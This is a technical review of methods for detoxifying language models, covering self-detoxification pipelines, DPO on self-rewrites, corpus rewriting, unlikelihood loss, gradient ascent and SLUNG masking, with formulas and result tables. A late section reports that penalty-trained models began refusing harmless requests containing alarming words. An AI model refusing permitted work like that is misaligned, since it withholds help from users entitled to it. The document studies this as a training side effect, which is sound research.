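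5. **Join the steps.** A template turns the results into one training text. It begins with the original prompt and the phrase "Let's detoxify step by step", calls the prompt toxic, and then gives the version with the blank, the clean version and the accepted continuation. For non-toxic prompts, the template calls the prompt safe and goes straight to the continuation.

Step 4 is necessary because a clean prompt doesn't guarantee a clean continuation. In one example, a paraphrasing tool had removed the profanity from a prompt about people with Wikipedia pages, but the untrained model's continuation still contained profanity. If the continuations have too little to do with the prompt or read badly, a short note about insufficient context replaces them. The 2024 version also adds a contrastive loss that uses toxic continuations as negative samples.

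Segment-CNN combines BERT, an older language model often used for classification, with a small network that scores segments. It learned from 10,000 comments from Jigsaw's public data, with scores from Perspective as labels. Its loss has one term for the whole text and one for its n segments:

L = CE(whole text) + (1/n) Σᵢ αᵢ · CE(segment i)

CE is cross-entropy, and αᵢ is 2 for toxic segments and 1 for others, so missing a toxic segment raises the loss more than a false alarm does. The researchers also inserted toxic phrases at random places in the training comments to give the classifier more toxic examples to train on.

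Segment length affects both toxicity and similarity. With one-word segments, the masked prompts had an average toxicity of 0.20 and a similarity of 0.83. With three-word segments, toxicity fell to 0.15, but similarity fell to 0.73 because the mask also removed harmless neighbouring words. Models trained on such data can learn to remove harmless words too. Given a prompt about being tired of something "to the point where I don't care", one trained model removed the word "to" along with the profanity and produced "tired of it, the point where i don't care".

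### How much of this is self-detoxification?

Tang and colleagues first tried to have the models find the toxic segments themselves. They gave each model a few worked examples and asked it to copy out the toxic part of a prompt. The models found only 3.8% to 13.1% of the toxic segments. Perspective's detection rate was 100% because its own labels were used as the correct answers. Even allowing for reasonable disagreements with Perspective, the models were far too weak to label their own training data.

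The 2023 version also tested the models on an easier task, classifying whole comments. GPT-2 XL recognized 23% of the toxic ones and LLaMA-7B 29%, while Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, recognized 82%. After SGEAT training, GPT-2 XL recognized only 7%, although it also raised fewer false alarms. Evidently, a model can learn to write less toxic text without getting better at recognizing toxicity.

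During the data phase, the model being detoxified only generates the continuations. Segment-CNN finds the toxic segments and GENIUS replaces them. Perspective labels Segment-CNN's training data, checks the candidates, and later evaluates the finished model.

The trained model, however, carries out all the steps without these tools, so the term "self-detoxification" fits the finished model but not the way its training data was made. In the 2023 experiments, models trained on CMD's data classified about 90% of prompts correctly and found toxic segments with about 95% accuracy. The finished model must write out the whole chain before each continuation, which makes every request slower.

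### Data written by ChatGPT

A stronger model could do all the steps instead. Tang and colleagues tested this with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that they call ChatGPT. They trained five models on data it generated and compared them with the same models trained on data from their own pipeline.

The share of toxic results was higher with ChatGPT's data for every model, at 3.3% to 4.7% compared with 0.9% to 1.4%. The continuations were also less similar to the prompts, at 0.48 or 0.49 compared with 0.52 to 0.57. But for four of the five models, the toxicity score was slightly lower with ChatGPT's data, for example 0.15 instead of 0.18 for LLaMA-13B. (These shares are much lower than toxicity probabilities in other papers. Untouched GPT-2 XL has only 2.2% on non-toxic prompts here, so the figures are useful only for comparisons within the paper.)

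A model can have a lower toxicity score overall and still cross the 0.5 threshold more often if it usually does well but sometimes fails badly. Missed insults would produce this pattern, because a model that overlooks an insult continues from the toxic prompt as before. Models trained on ChatGPT's data found toxic segments with an accuracy of only 77% to 80%. The researchers explain only the lower scores, which they attribute to OpenAI's training of ChatGPT with human feedback.

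The two data sets also differ in style. One prompt addresses a group of people with a crude insult and asks what they will do "about the", where it breaks off. The CMD data delete the insult and continue with people on welfare. ChatGPT's version calls the people "folks" and continues with a mysterious device in some ancient ruins. The second continuation is more inventive, but it is little like what an angry commenter would write next.

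### Self-Reflective Detoxification

Self-Reflective Detoxification, a 2026 method by Zhang, Jiang and Zou, uses a single instruction-trained model to write text, judge it and rewrite it, so it needs no separate detector.

The model first builds a list of warning words, which the researchers call signals. It continues 8,000 prompts from ToxiGen and marks the parts of its output that it classifies as toxic. The words it marks most often go on the list. The top five for Llama 3.1 8B were "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible". Qwen2.5 7B's list also included "not", because the models had marked whole phrases about groups "not capable" of something, and every word in a marked phrase counts.

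The model then generates text from new prompts, and a program compares each new word with the list. When a word matches, the model classifies the text so far as toxic or not toxic. If it classifies the text as toxic, it rewrites it, the program stores the original and the rewrite as a pair, and generation resumes from the rewrite. One prompt can therefore produce several pairs. With 50 signals, 3,000 prompts produced 3,944 pairs for Llama 3.1 8B.

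A longer list of signals catches more toxic passages. For the same model, 6,000 prompts yielded 1,383 pairs with five signals, 7,520 with 50 and 11,423 with 100. The researchers chose 50 as the best balance between detoxification and computing time. Perspective, which they used only for measurement, classified at most 0.02% of the rewrites as toxic.

For the fine-tuning step, they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method for training on pairs of better and worse answers. If r is the rewrite and t the toxic original, the loss for one pair is

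−log σ( β [ log(p_new(r) / p_old(r)) − log(p_new(t) / p_old(t)) ] )

Here p_old is the probability from the model before training, p_new is the probability from the model being trained, β is a scaling factor and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the difference in the brackets is log 4. With β = 1, the sigmoid σ equals 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

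The toxic share of Llama 3.2 3B's outputs on ToxiGen prompts fell from 33.7% to 8.0%, an even larger drop than for the two bigger models described earlier. Self-Reflective Detoxification used fewer tools than CMD, the method it modestly outperformed in the earlier comparison on equal prompts.

The improvement carries over only partly to other kinds of text. On prompts from ParaDetox, the set of human rewrites, training on ToxiGen pairs lowered the toxic share only from 9.2% to 7.3%. Training on pairs the model made from ParaDetox prompts lowered it to 6.4%. Developers would therefore do better to collect prompts that resemble the ones users will send.

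The claim that the method needs no outside module is true only in the sense that no other model or service helps make the pairs. The prompts come from ToxiGen, and people wrote the examples that show the model how to rewrite. The model's ability to judge toxicity also comes largely from earlier instruction training, much of which relied on human feedback. In the researchers' test, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 53% of harmless ToxiGen texts, compared with 1.1% for the instruction-trained version.

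### Can newer models find toxic text reliably?

In that test, the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B missed none of the toxic texts, but these were whole statements from ToxiGen, so the result may not carry over to finding toxic segments. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, also found ToxiGen's labels particularly noisy, because they depend on the prompt that produced each text and not on the text itself. Near-perfect agreement with noisy labels is a little suspicious, and the models may have seen this public data set in training.

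Results on text written by people are weaker. Zhang, Jiang and Zou also tested Llama 3.2 3B on tweets containing implicit hate speech. Averaged over toxic and harmless texts, its accuracy was 93% on ToxiGen but 69% on the tweets.

Atil and colleagues asked trained annotators to label posts and mark the toxic words in them. Large language models were nearly as good as small, purpose-trained classifiers at deciding whether a text was toxic. GPT-4o found 85% of the toxic texts and Llama 3.1 70B found 86%. Marking the toxic words was much harder. In the table, recall is the share of the annotators' marked words that a model also marked, and precision is the share of the model's marked words that the annotators also marked.

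| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 48% |
| SpanBERT (small, trained for the task) | 71% | 72% |

GPT-4o found more of the toxic words than SpanBERT, but nearly half of what it marked was harmless by the annotators' standard. Having models reason before answering gave mixed results. People also disagree about where a toxic passage begins and ends. The annotators' agreement was 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so no model could match their marks exactly.

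How well models find toxic text also depends on language and setting. In *ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 without special training found only 59% of the toxic texts in one Chinese data set and 36% in another, while a small trained classifier found 86% and 84%. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025) tested models on comments by software developers, and the best model without special training found 54% of the toxic ones.

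In these tests, newer models have mostly overcome the weakness when they only need to recognize a toxic English statement, but not when they need to mark exact passages. None of the tests includes a model released in 2026. Li and colleagues suggest that large models are better at locating toxic passages once a text has been identified as toxic, but they still used a trained classifier to flag suspicious passages before Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the final ones. CMD divides the work in a similar way.

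Self-Reflective Detoxification avoids this problem by judging and rewriting whole texts. Overlooking an insult also does less damage, because the method only loses a possible training pair. The same mistake in CMD produces a training text in which a toxic prompt is labeled safe and then continued. But Self-Reflective Detoxification misses toxic text that contains no word from its word list, because such text never reaches the yes-or-no check.

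### Rewriting the corpus itself

CMD starts from prompts, and Self-Reflective Detoxification starts from a model's output. Shao and colleagues instead rewrote an existing corpus so that a model could train on the clean version rather than the original. They gave Qwen2.5 3B each text in a collection of hate speech and instructed it to make the harmful content acceptable.

A second model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, acts as an anti-expert. It has trained on the original hate speech, so the tokens it favours more strongly than the rewriting model does are probably toxic. At each step, a program measures the distance δ between the two models' probability distributions and converts it to a strength between 0 and 1:

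α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

The program then picks the tokens that the anti-expert favours most relative to the rewriter and lowers their logits:

new logit = rewriter's logit − α · |anti-expert's logit|

A larger distance makes the program penalize more tokens, and each one more heavily. In the earlier example, the rewriter's logits for "stranger", "mystery" and "idiot" were 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the anti-expert's are 0, 0 and 2. If the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, δ is 0.70 and α is 0.35. The anti-expert gives only "idiot" a higher probability than the rewriter does, so the rewriter's logit for "idiot" drops from 0 to −0.69 and the word's probability falls from 9.0% to 4.7%.

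Adding the same number to all of the anti-expert's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged but changes the logits' absolute values and therefore the penalty. If the logits were 1, 1 and 3, for example, the anti-expert would make the same predictions, but "idiot" would lose 1.04 instead of 0.69.

For each text, the rewriter produces three versions at each of six temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. The program chooses among the 18 candidates using a score that weights low toxicity, as measured by Detoxify, and similarity to the original equally. Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned several models on 640 of the rewritten texts. They left hate speech about disability out of the training data to see whether the effect would extend to a new category.

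| Model | Toxicity probability before and after | Same, for disability | MMLU accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54% → 18% | 40% → 19% | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% → 16% | 55% → 18% | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% → 16% | 84% → 19% | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% → 13% | 56% → 15% | 39.3% → 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% → 20% | 54% → 24% | 47.2% → 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% → 20% | 41% → 25% | 49.4% → 46.4% |

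The abstract reports a reduction from 42% to 18% for GPT-2 XL, but the 42% comes from the best competing methods, not the unmodified model. The improvements are large for so little training text, and they extend well to the new category. However, Detoxify was used both to choose the rewrites and to score the trained models.

The anti-expert accounts for much of the improvement when the rewriter is medium-sized. In a simpler setup, GPT-2 XL had a toxicity probability of 48% after training on rewrites made with the instruction alone, and 26% when the anti-expert was added. The anti-expert made almost no difference for the 7-billion-parameter rewriter, so a developer with a strong rewriting model may not need one. The new formula also doesn't always beat ordinary contrastive decoding, an older method that subtracts one model's predictions from another's. On LLaMA2-7B, the toxicity probability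 was 15% with the older method and 16% with the new one.

Shao and colleagues also recommend the rewritten corpus for pretraining, but they tested it only by fine-tuning models that had already learned from ordinary web text. It is still unknown whether a model that never saw the toxic originals would behave better. Rewriting a pretraining corpus would also be a big job. By the 2020 estimate, GPT-2's training data contained about 340,000 toxic documents, so generating 18 candidates for each would mean more than six million rewrites.

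### Outside help, cost and preserved meaning

| | CMD | Self-Reflective Detoxification | Corpus rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that gets rewritten | Toxic parts of prompts | The model's own toxic output | An existing corpus |
| Outside help in making the data | Segment-CNN, GENIUS, Perspective, a similarity model | ToxiGen prompts and human-written examples | A rewriting model, an anti-expert, Detoxify, an embedding model |
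| Main cost | Up to five attempts per step, then longer output for every request | 3 to 11 hours per 3,000 prompts | 18 candidates per text |
| Similarity to the original | 0.73 to 0.83 after masking | 0.79 | 0.87 with three candidates |

Self-Reflective Detoxification needs the least outside help, and it is the only one of the three methods that does not use the evaluation classifier to make the data. Llama 3.1 8B took 6.5 hours to process 3,000 prompts. At that rate, the 20,000 prompts in the main experiment would take about 43 hours. Corpus rewriting takes more computation per text, but other models can reuse the result. CMD requires extra computation even after training because its output is longer.

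The similarity scores come from different embedding models and different texts, so they can't be used to judge which method preserves meaning best. Zhang, Jiang and Zou make one direct comparison, in which the human rewrites in ParaDetox scored 0.93 and their own rewrites scored 0.79. They attribute the gap to people changing single words, while their method rewrites whole sentences for fluency. But the instructions also push the model to change what a sentence claims. One example turns a complaint that some students are lazy into a statement that they "may benefit from additional motivation and support".

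Some rewrites that Shao and colleagues print show how hard it is to define success. A hostile remark about foreigners became "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on", which is harmless but says nearly the opposite. Another rewrite removed the slur from a claim that Jews are in charge, leaving "the Jews have taken control". This preserves the original meaning, so a model trained on it still learns the conspiracy theory in politer words.

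## Lowering the probability of toxic tokens with the unlikelihood loss

A developer with pairs of toxic texts and acceptable rewrites can train a model on the difference between them. Often the developer has only toxic text that a classifier has flagged, such as the half of the documents that SGEAT throws away. The developer can still train on this text with the unlikelihood loss, which lowers the probability of each unwanted token and requires no acceptable version for comparison.

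### A penalty for repetition

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov et al., 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. When a model trained on Wikipedia articles without this loss continued passages by always choosing the most likely token, about 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

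If the model gives an unwanted token the probability p, the loss is

−log(1 − p)

The loss is close to zero for an unlikely token and grows without limit as the token's probability approaches 100%. It is 0.05 at a probability of 5%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%.

The token-level form adds this penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy loss at every position of a human text:

−log p(actual next token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

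The sum covers all unwanted tokens c, and the weight α sets the strength of the penalty. Welleck and colleagues treated every token that had already appeared in the passage as unwanted, unless it was the actual next token. Repeats fell from 44% to 28%, and perplexity rose from 25.64 to 26.91.

The sequence-level form works on text the model has written itself. The model continues a 50-token opening with 100 tokens, a program looks for repeated phrases, and the loss penalizes the tokens in them. Half of the training updates use this penalty, and the rest use the model's earlier loss on human text. After 1,500 updates, repeats fell from 44% to 14%, and perplexity improved slightly to 25.42. Using both forms lowered repeats to 6%. Crowd workers found the resulting text more natural than the original model's in 41 of 50 comparisons.

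For detoxification, a developer can take over the sequence-level procedure almost unchanged and replace the search for repeated phrases with a toxicity classifier.

### When no correct token is known

In Welleck's token-level form, the human text supplies a correct next token at every position. In a toxic text, the actual next token may be the very one to avoid. The developer then has to drop the cross-entropy term at that position and keep only the penalty:

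L = −Σ log p(acceptable tokens) − α Σ log(1 − p(toxic tokens))

Each probability is still conditional on all the earlier text, so the model's context includes the toxic tokens when it predicts later ones. The penalty doesn't specify a replacement, so the gradient determines which other tokens gain the probability taken from the toxic token.

Let p be the toxic token's probability and pᵢ the probability of some other token i. Under the softmax function, raising the toxic token's logit slightly raises p at a rate of p(1 − p), and raising token i's logit lowers p at a rate of p·pᵢ. The slope of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1 / (1 − p). Multiplying gives the slope of the loss for each logit:

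toxic token: p

other token i: −p · pᵢ / (1 − p)

Training moves each logit in the direction that lowers the loss, so the toxic token's logit falls in proportion to its probability p, and the other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities.

Suppose the prompt is "Shut up, you complete" and the training text continues with "idiot", which the model gives a probability of 60%. The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − 0.60), or 0.916. The table shows the effect of steps of size 1 directly on the logits.

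| Next token | Before | Change in logit, first step | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 60% | −0.600 | 38% | 19% |
| moron | 25% | +0.375 | 42% | 61% |
| stranger | 10% | +0.150 | 13% | 14% |
| mystery | 5% | +0.075 | 6% | 6% |

In the first step, "moron" receives 78% of the probability that "idiot" loses. The chance of an insult falls from 85% to 80% and is still 80% after three steps. Meanwhile, the loss drops from 0.92 to 0.21, so a developer watching only the loss would think training was going well.

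*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the same rule for reinforcement learning, where training also lowers the probability of bad outputs. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. The outcome changes considerably when the correct token is known. If the text had supplied "stranger" as the correct token and α were 1, the first step would have raised "stranger" from 10% to 36% and lowered "idiot" to 23%.

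Other toxic texts in the training set will probably contain "moron" after similar openings, and the loss will then penalize that word too. The method therefore needs enough toxic examples to cover the common variants of an insult.

When both insults are marked as unwanted at the same position, the penalty on one can raise the probability of the other, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*. In the example, the slope for "moron" becomes 0.25 × (1 − 0.60/0.40) = −0.125, so its logit rises and its probability goes from 25% to 33%. A developer can avoid this by penalizing the combined probability of the two words, with −log(1 − 0.85). Both logits then fall, and the chance of an insult drops from 85% to 68% after one step. Two later losses, CRINGE and CLICK, instead compare the toxic text with an alternative.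 The next section gives results comparing them directly with unlikelihood.

### Gradient ascent pushes hardest at the wrong time

A simpler way to make toxic text less likely is to reverse ordinary training and minimize log p, where p is the probability the model gives a toxic token. This is called gradient ascent because it increases the cross-entropy loss instead of decreasing it. The slope of log p with respect to the logits is 1 − p for the toxic token and −pᵢ for every other token i. Multiplying these slopes by p / (1 − p), the odds of the toxic token, gives the slopes of the unlikelihood loss. The two methods therefore change the logits in the same direction, but the sizes of the changes can differ greatly.

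| Probability of the toxic token | Push on its logit, unlikelihood | Push on its logit, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 9% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Gradient ascent makes only a tiny update when the model is almost certain to produce the insult, and a nearly full-sized one when the insult's probability is already close to zero. These later updates still change the probabilities of the other tokens. Suppose "idiot" is down to 0.1% and the other three words have kept their relative proportions, which puts "moron" at 62%. Another step of gradient ascent raises "moron" to 72%, mostly by taking probability from the harmless words. A step on the unlikelihood loss leaves it at 62%.

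*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the same problem in preference training, citing earlier work that found it even in a simple classifier. When training pushes down an option that is already very unlikely, probability shifts toward the most likely option. The paper adds a gate that shrinks the gradient when the probability is extremely low, and the odds factor in the unlikelihood loss has a similar effect. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a badly placed negative gradient can also change the model's predictions for other inputs, because all of them depend on the same weights.

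Gradient ascent can still work well if a developer applies it to only a small share of the tokens. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) identified the tokens most responsible for toxic output using influence functions, which estimate how much each training token contributes to a behaviour. They then trained models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, with gradient ascent on at most 2% of the tokens and ordinary training on the rest. The toxicity probability of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on all prompts was 59% with ordinary training, 36% with toxic documents filtered out and 6.5% with their method.

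Validation perplexity rose from 18.74 to 22.22, and from 17.83 to 23.01 for a Llama 3.2 model of similar size. When Coalson and colleagues applied the method to models that had already finished ordinary training, perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, and toxicity probability still fell by a factor of at least 3.9. They did not try the unlikelihood loss on the same tokens, so it is unclear how much of the perplexity increase during pretraining came from gradient ascent in particular.

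### Unlikelihood from the start of training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested the unlikelihood loss as a pretraining method. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 3.3 billion tokens and used Detoxify to score every sentence. Among the methods they compared were:

- **Filtering:** they discarded the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the others to keep the amount of training the same.
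- **Conditional training:** they put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence and had the trained model write after a "good" marker.
- **Unlikelihood:** they used cross-entropy for sentences with acceptable scores and the unlikelihood loss for every token in the others.

Unprompted text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 from the ordinary model and 0.0011 from the conditionally trained model. Filtering reduced toxicity the second most, and unlikelihood reduced it considerably but less than the other two methods. The markers used in conditional training worked far better here than in the 2020 experiment by Gehman and colleagues, who marked whole documents. Korbak and colleagues report that markers worked substantially better on sentences than on longer stretches of text.

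The ranking changed when an OpenAI model wrote prompts designed to draw out offensive replies and refined them over ten rounds. The model trained with the unlikelihood loss was the most robust to these prompts by a wide margin. It was also unusually robust on a fixed set of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, so the result doesn't depend on the OpenAI model's prompts.

However, the unlikelihood model had very low accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, while the model trained with conditional training scored slightly higher than the ordinary model. The unlikelihood model's samples were as varied as the ordinary model's but slightly more repetitive, which is surprising because the unlikelihood loss was invented to prevent repetition.

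Labelling whole sentences as toxic could explain much of the damage. If a classifier flags the sentence "My neighbour is a complete idiot", this version of the loss penalizes every word in it. The model then learns to avoid "is" after "My neighbour", although the word is grammatical and harmless there. The damage may also have contributed to the robustness, because a model that follows its prompt less closely is harder to prompt into toxic output. In a separate experiment on personal data such as addresses and phone numbers, the unlikelihood loss preserved LAMBADA accuracy, but it reduced leaks only slightly and was the least robust method under attack.

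All of these models had only 124 million parameters. Fine-tuning an ordinary model with the same kinds of feedback was less effective than using the feedback from the start, even when fine-tuning took up half of the training. Adding the penalty to an existing model is therefore unlikely to make it as robust.

### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

A model that has never read toxic text is poorly prepared to moderate it or respond to it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), which keeps toxic tokens in the training text as context but does not train the model to predict them. The masked version sets the loss on these tokens to zero. The other version lowers their probability with the unlikelihood loss, using a weight of 1.

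The researchers started from a nearly finished version of OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had carefully filtered its training data for toxicity. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its training, but replaced about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed the original toxicity filter, about 212 million tokens in total. A classifier scored each sentence in these documents, and nearly half of the tokens were in harmless sentences, so the document filter had discarded a lot of acceptable text.

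The table shows how each model treated the three groups of Reddit sentences, and its perplexity on harmless Reddit text it was not trained on.

| Model | Not toxic (97 million tokens) | Possibly toxic (81 million) | Definitely toxic (34 million) | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
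| Toxic baseline | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | Ordinary loss | No loss | No loss | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Unlikelihood loss | 17.91 |

Perplexity on the general training corpus was 10.82 or 10.83 for all four retrained models, so the penalty did no visible harm on that text. On harmless Reddit text, however, the unlikelihood model had a perplexity of 17.91, compared with 17.14 for the masked model. The researchers suggest that the loss moved the model away from Reddit's style in general, including the style of acceptable posts. The unlikelihood model still did better on Reddit text than the original OLMo, but its improvement was only about half as large as the masked model's.

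The masked and unlikelihood models also differ in how their training handled the possibly toxic sentences, so the gap between them does not come only from the difference in losses. The toxic baseline is a better comparison for the unlikelihood model, because the two differ only in the loss on the 34 million definitely toxic tokens. Compared with that baseline, the unlikelihood loss raised perplexity by 0.50.

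To measure toxic output, the researchers had each model continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, always choosing the most likely token, and scored the continuations with Perspective. This is a much gentler test than taking the worst of 25 samples. To measure recognition of toxicity, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations and checked how well it separated toxic comments from harmless ones.

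Both versions of SLUNG recognized toxicity better than the toxic baseline and produced much less toxic text. The original OLMo wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognizing toxicity. Training on the harmless Reddit sentences alone did not improve recognition, so models seem to need exposure to toxic text to get better at recognizing it. After instruction training, both SLUNG models still had the best combinations of low toxicity and good recognition. Detoxifying a model therefore doesn't have to weaken its ability to recognize toxicity, although SGEAT seemed to do so in GPT-2 XL.

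A smaller experiment varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens within a billion tokens of training. Masking and unlikelihood both did well with little toxic text. With more toxic text, masking kept improving recognition while only slightly increasing toxic output, and it gave better results than unlikelihood. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences mean little.

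### What happens to mislabelled tokens

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues excluded the possibly toxic sentences from the penalty because including them had made the model slightly worse. When the classifier flags a harmless token by mistake, the unlikelihood loss teaches the model to avoid that token, whereas masking only loses a training example.

The gradient of the unlikelihood loss pushes down each flagged token in proportion to its probability, so wrongly flagging a harmless word can have a large effect. Harmless words are often very predictable, while an insult may have a modest probability at any one position. Suppose a classifier flags ten tokens. Nine are insults with a probability of 9% each, and the tenth is an ordinary word with a probability of 60%. The pushes on the insults add up to 0.81, and the push on the ordinary word is 0.60. The one mistake therefore receives 43% of the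 total push, even though nine of the ten flags are correct.

Ordinary training on unflagged text counteracts some of this. Suppose a word makes up a share f of the next tokens in some context, and the classifier flags a share m of its occurrences and no other words. The total loss is then lowest when the model gives the word a probability of

f(1 − m) / (1 − fm + αfm)

Setting α to zero gives the result for masking. The table compares an insult that the classifier usually flags and a harmless word that it sometimes flags.

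| Word | Share of next tokens | Share flagged | Probability with masking | Unlikelihood, α = 1 | Unlikelihood, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 9% | 90% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Harmless word | 60% | 10% | 57% | 54% | 35% |

Masking alone removes most of the insult's probability, because training on the acceptable alternatives shifts that probability to them. Raising α from 1 to 10 lowers the insult's probability by another 0.4 percentage points, but it also lowers the harmless word's probability by 19 points. If a model still produces insults that the classifier misses, better labels will therefore help more than a larger α. The penalty has a clearer advantage over masking in contexts where the training data contain almost no acceptable continuations, because masking then leaves the model with almost nothing to learn from.

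The penalty does little damage when the labels are exact. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo on facts about invented authors and marked the authors' names as tokens to avoid. After ordinary fine-tuning, 34% of the model's answers contained a name. Masking reduced this to 4.1% and unlikelihood to 1.5%. The share of fully correct answers was 28% after ordinary fine-tuning, 21% with masking and 22% with unlikelihood. Unlikelihood suppressed the names slightly better than masking without losing more facts, but masking alone achieved most of the reduction.

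A masked token still influences the model, which reads it as context. SLUNG intends this, but it would be a drawback for a developer who wanted the text to have no effect. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) deliberately corrupted training text and found that masking the loss on the replaced words undid none of the damage from one type of replacement. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also tests a stricter option, replacing each flagged token with a placeholder so that the model cannot read it.

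### Signs of too strong a penalty

In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) applied a related loss to harmful answers that the models had produced themselves. They first trained four base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to follow instructions, without any safety training, and used OpenAI's moderation service to help collect 1,000 harmful answers to toxic prompts. They then trained the base models again on 20,000 ordinary instruction examples while penalizing the harmful answers.

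Their loss, NLCL, is −log(1 − Q), where Q is the probability of the entire answer rather than of a single token. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the loss as written and its gradient would be almost zero. But NLCL worked in their tests, so their code probably averages over tokens, as does ORPO, the method they adapted. Q would then be 0.5 in this example, and the loss 0.69.

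They compared NLCL with a loss based on earth mover distance (EMD), which measures how much probability must move to turn one distribution into another, and how far. Here the distance between two tokens depends on how different their embeddings are, so the loss takes their meaning into account. Moving probability from "idiot" to "moron" reduces this loss only slightly, because the two words are close together. The loss therefore directly addresses the problem of a penalized insult being replaced by its nearest variant.

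EMD outperformed NLCL when harmful training examples were scarce. With only 100 harmful answers in training, Llama 7B gave 55 harmful responses to 518 test prompts under NLCL and 5 under EMD, while Llama 13B gave 74 and 6. With 1,000 harmful answers, Llama 7B gave no harmful responses under either loss. EMD also produced slightly better ordinary answers. The test prompts covered malicious requests and controversial topics as well as hateful speech, so these results may not carry over fully to toxic continuations.

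Both losses made the models refuse more harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, even though none of the training examples contained a refusal. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham tried to reduce these refusals by adding another language model's answers to 3,335 harmless prompts with toxic-sounding words. The trained model then became less safe, so they raised the weight of the penalty. After that, it started giving non-English answers under both losses.

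They attribute the problem to the machine-written answers, but the penalty could also have caused it. The problem appeared only after they had changed both the data and the penalty's weight, and in the example they print, it got worse as the weight increased. The penalty doesn't specify which answer should replace the ones it penalizes, so if every likely English answer loses probability, an answer in another language may become the most likely. Separating the two causes would require raising the weight without the added data.

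Too strong a penalty can also destroy grammar. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 with both forms of unlikelihood and found that at one learning rate the model produced strings of unrelated words, including "blind" many times in a row, so they had to lower the learning rate tenfold. Measuring the share of repeated words did not detect the problem, because some garbled passages had the same share as fluent text from another method.

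Welleck and colleagues penalized randomly chosen tokens in a model's own continuations, whether or not the tokens were repeats. Penalizing 10% of the tokens reduced repeats from 43% to 25% and slightly improved perplexity. When they penalized 90%, repeats stayed at 43% and the model used half as many different words as before. Because penalizing random tokens in a model's own text can improve a score, a fair test of detoxification would include a model trained with a penalty on the same number of random tokens.

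### Choosing the weight

The best value of α varies between training runs, because the strength of the penalty also depends on the learning rate and on how many tokens the classifier flags. Korbak and colleagues searched over combinations of α and the toxicity threshold, and retuned the learning rate and batch size for each combination. They chose the best one based on the toxicity of the model's samples and how well the model predicted text written by GPT-3. The unlikelihood model they chose still did badly on LAMBADA, so measuring how well a model predicts general text is not a sufficient check.

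A weight of 1 is a reasonable starting point for token-level labels. It caused only moderate damage in SLUNG, and by the formula for mislabelled words, it lowers a harmless word's probability only slightly more than masking does. The developer should penalize only tokens that the classifier flags with high confidence, and mix in plenty of ordinary training text. If a token-level classifier isn't available, masking is safer than penalizing whole sentences.

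The most useful quality check is validation perplexity on harmless text from the same source as the toxic text. In SLUNG, perplexity on the general corpus did not reveal the damage that showed up on Reddit text. A developer can train models with a few weights for the unlikelihood loss, such as 0.3, 1 and 3, and a masked model for comparison, then discard any weight that raises perplexity on the harmless text without clearly reducing toxicity. Reading some of the output can also reveal garbled text, changes of language and unnecessary refusals.

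The length of training also affects how often a model refuses unnecessarily. In the tests by Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, unnecessary refusals were rare early in training, when the models were still fairly unsafe, and became more common as safety improved. Models trained on explicit refusals showed the same trade-off. A developer can save several versions during training and choose among them, but changing the loss did not improve the trade-off.

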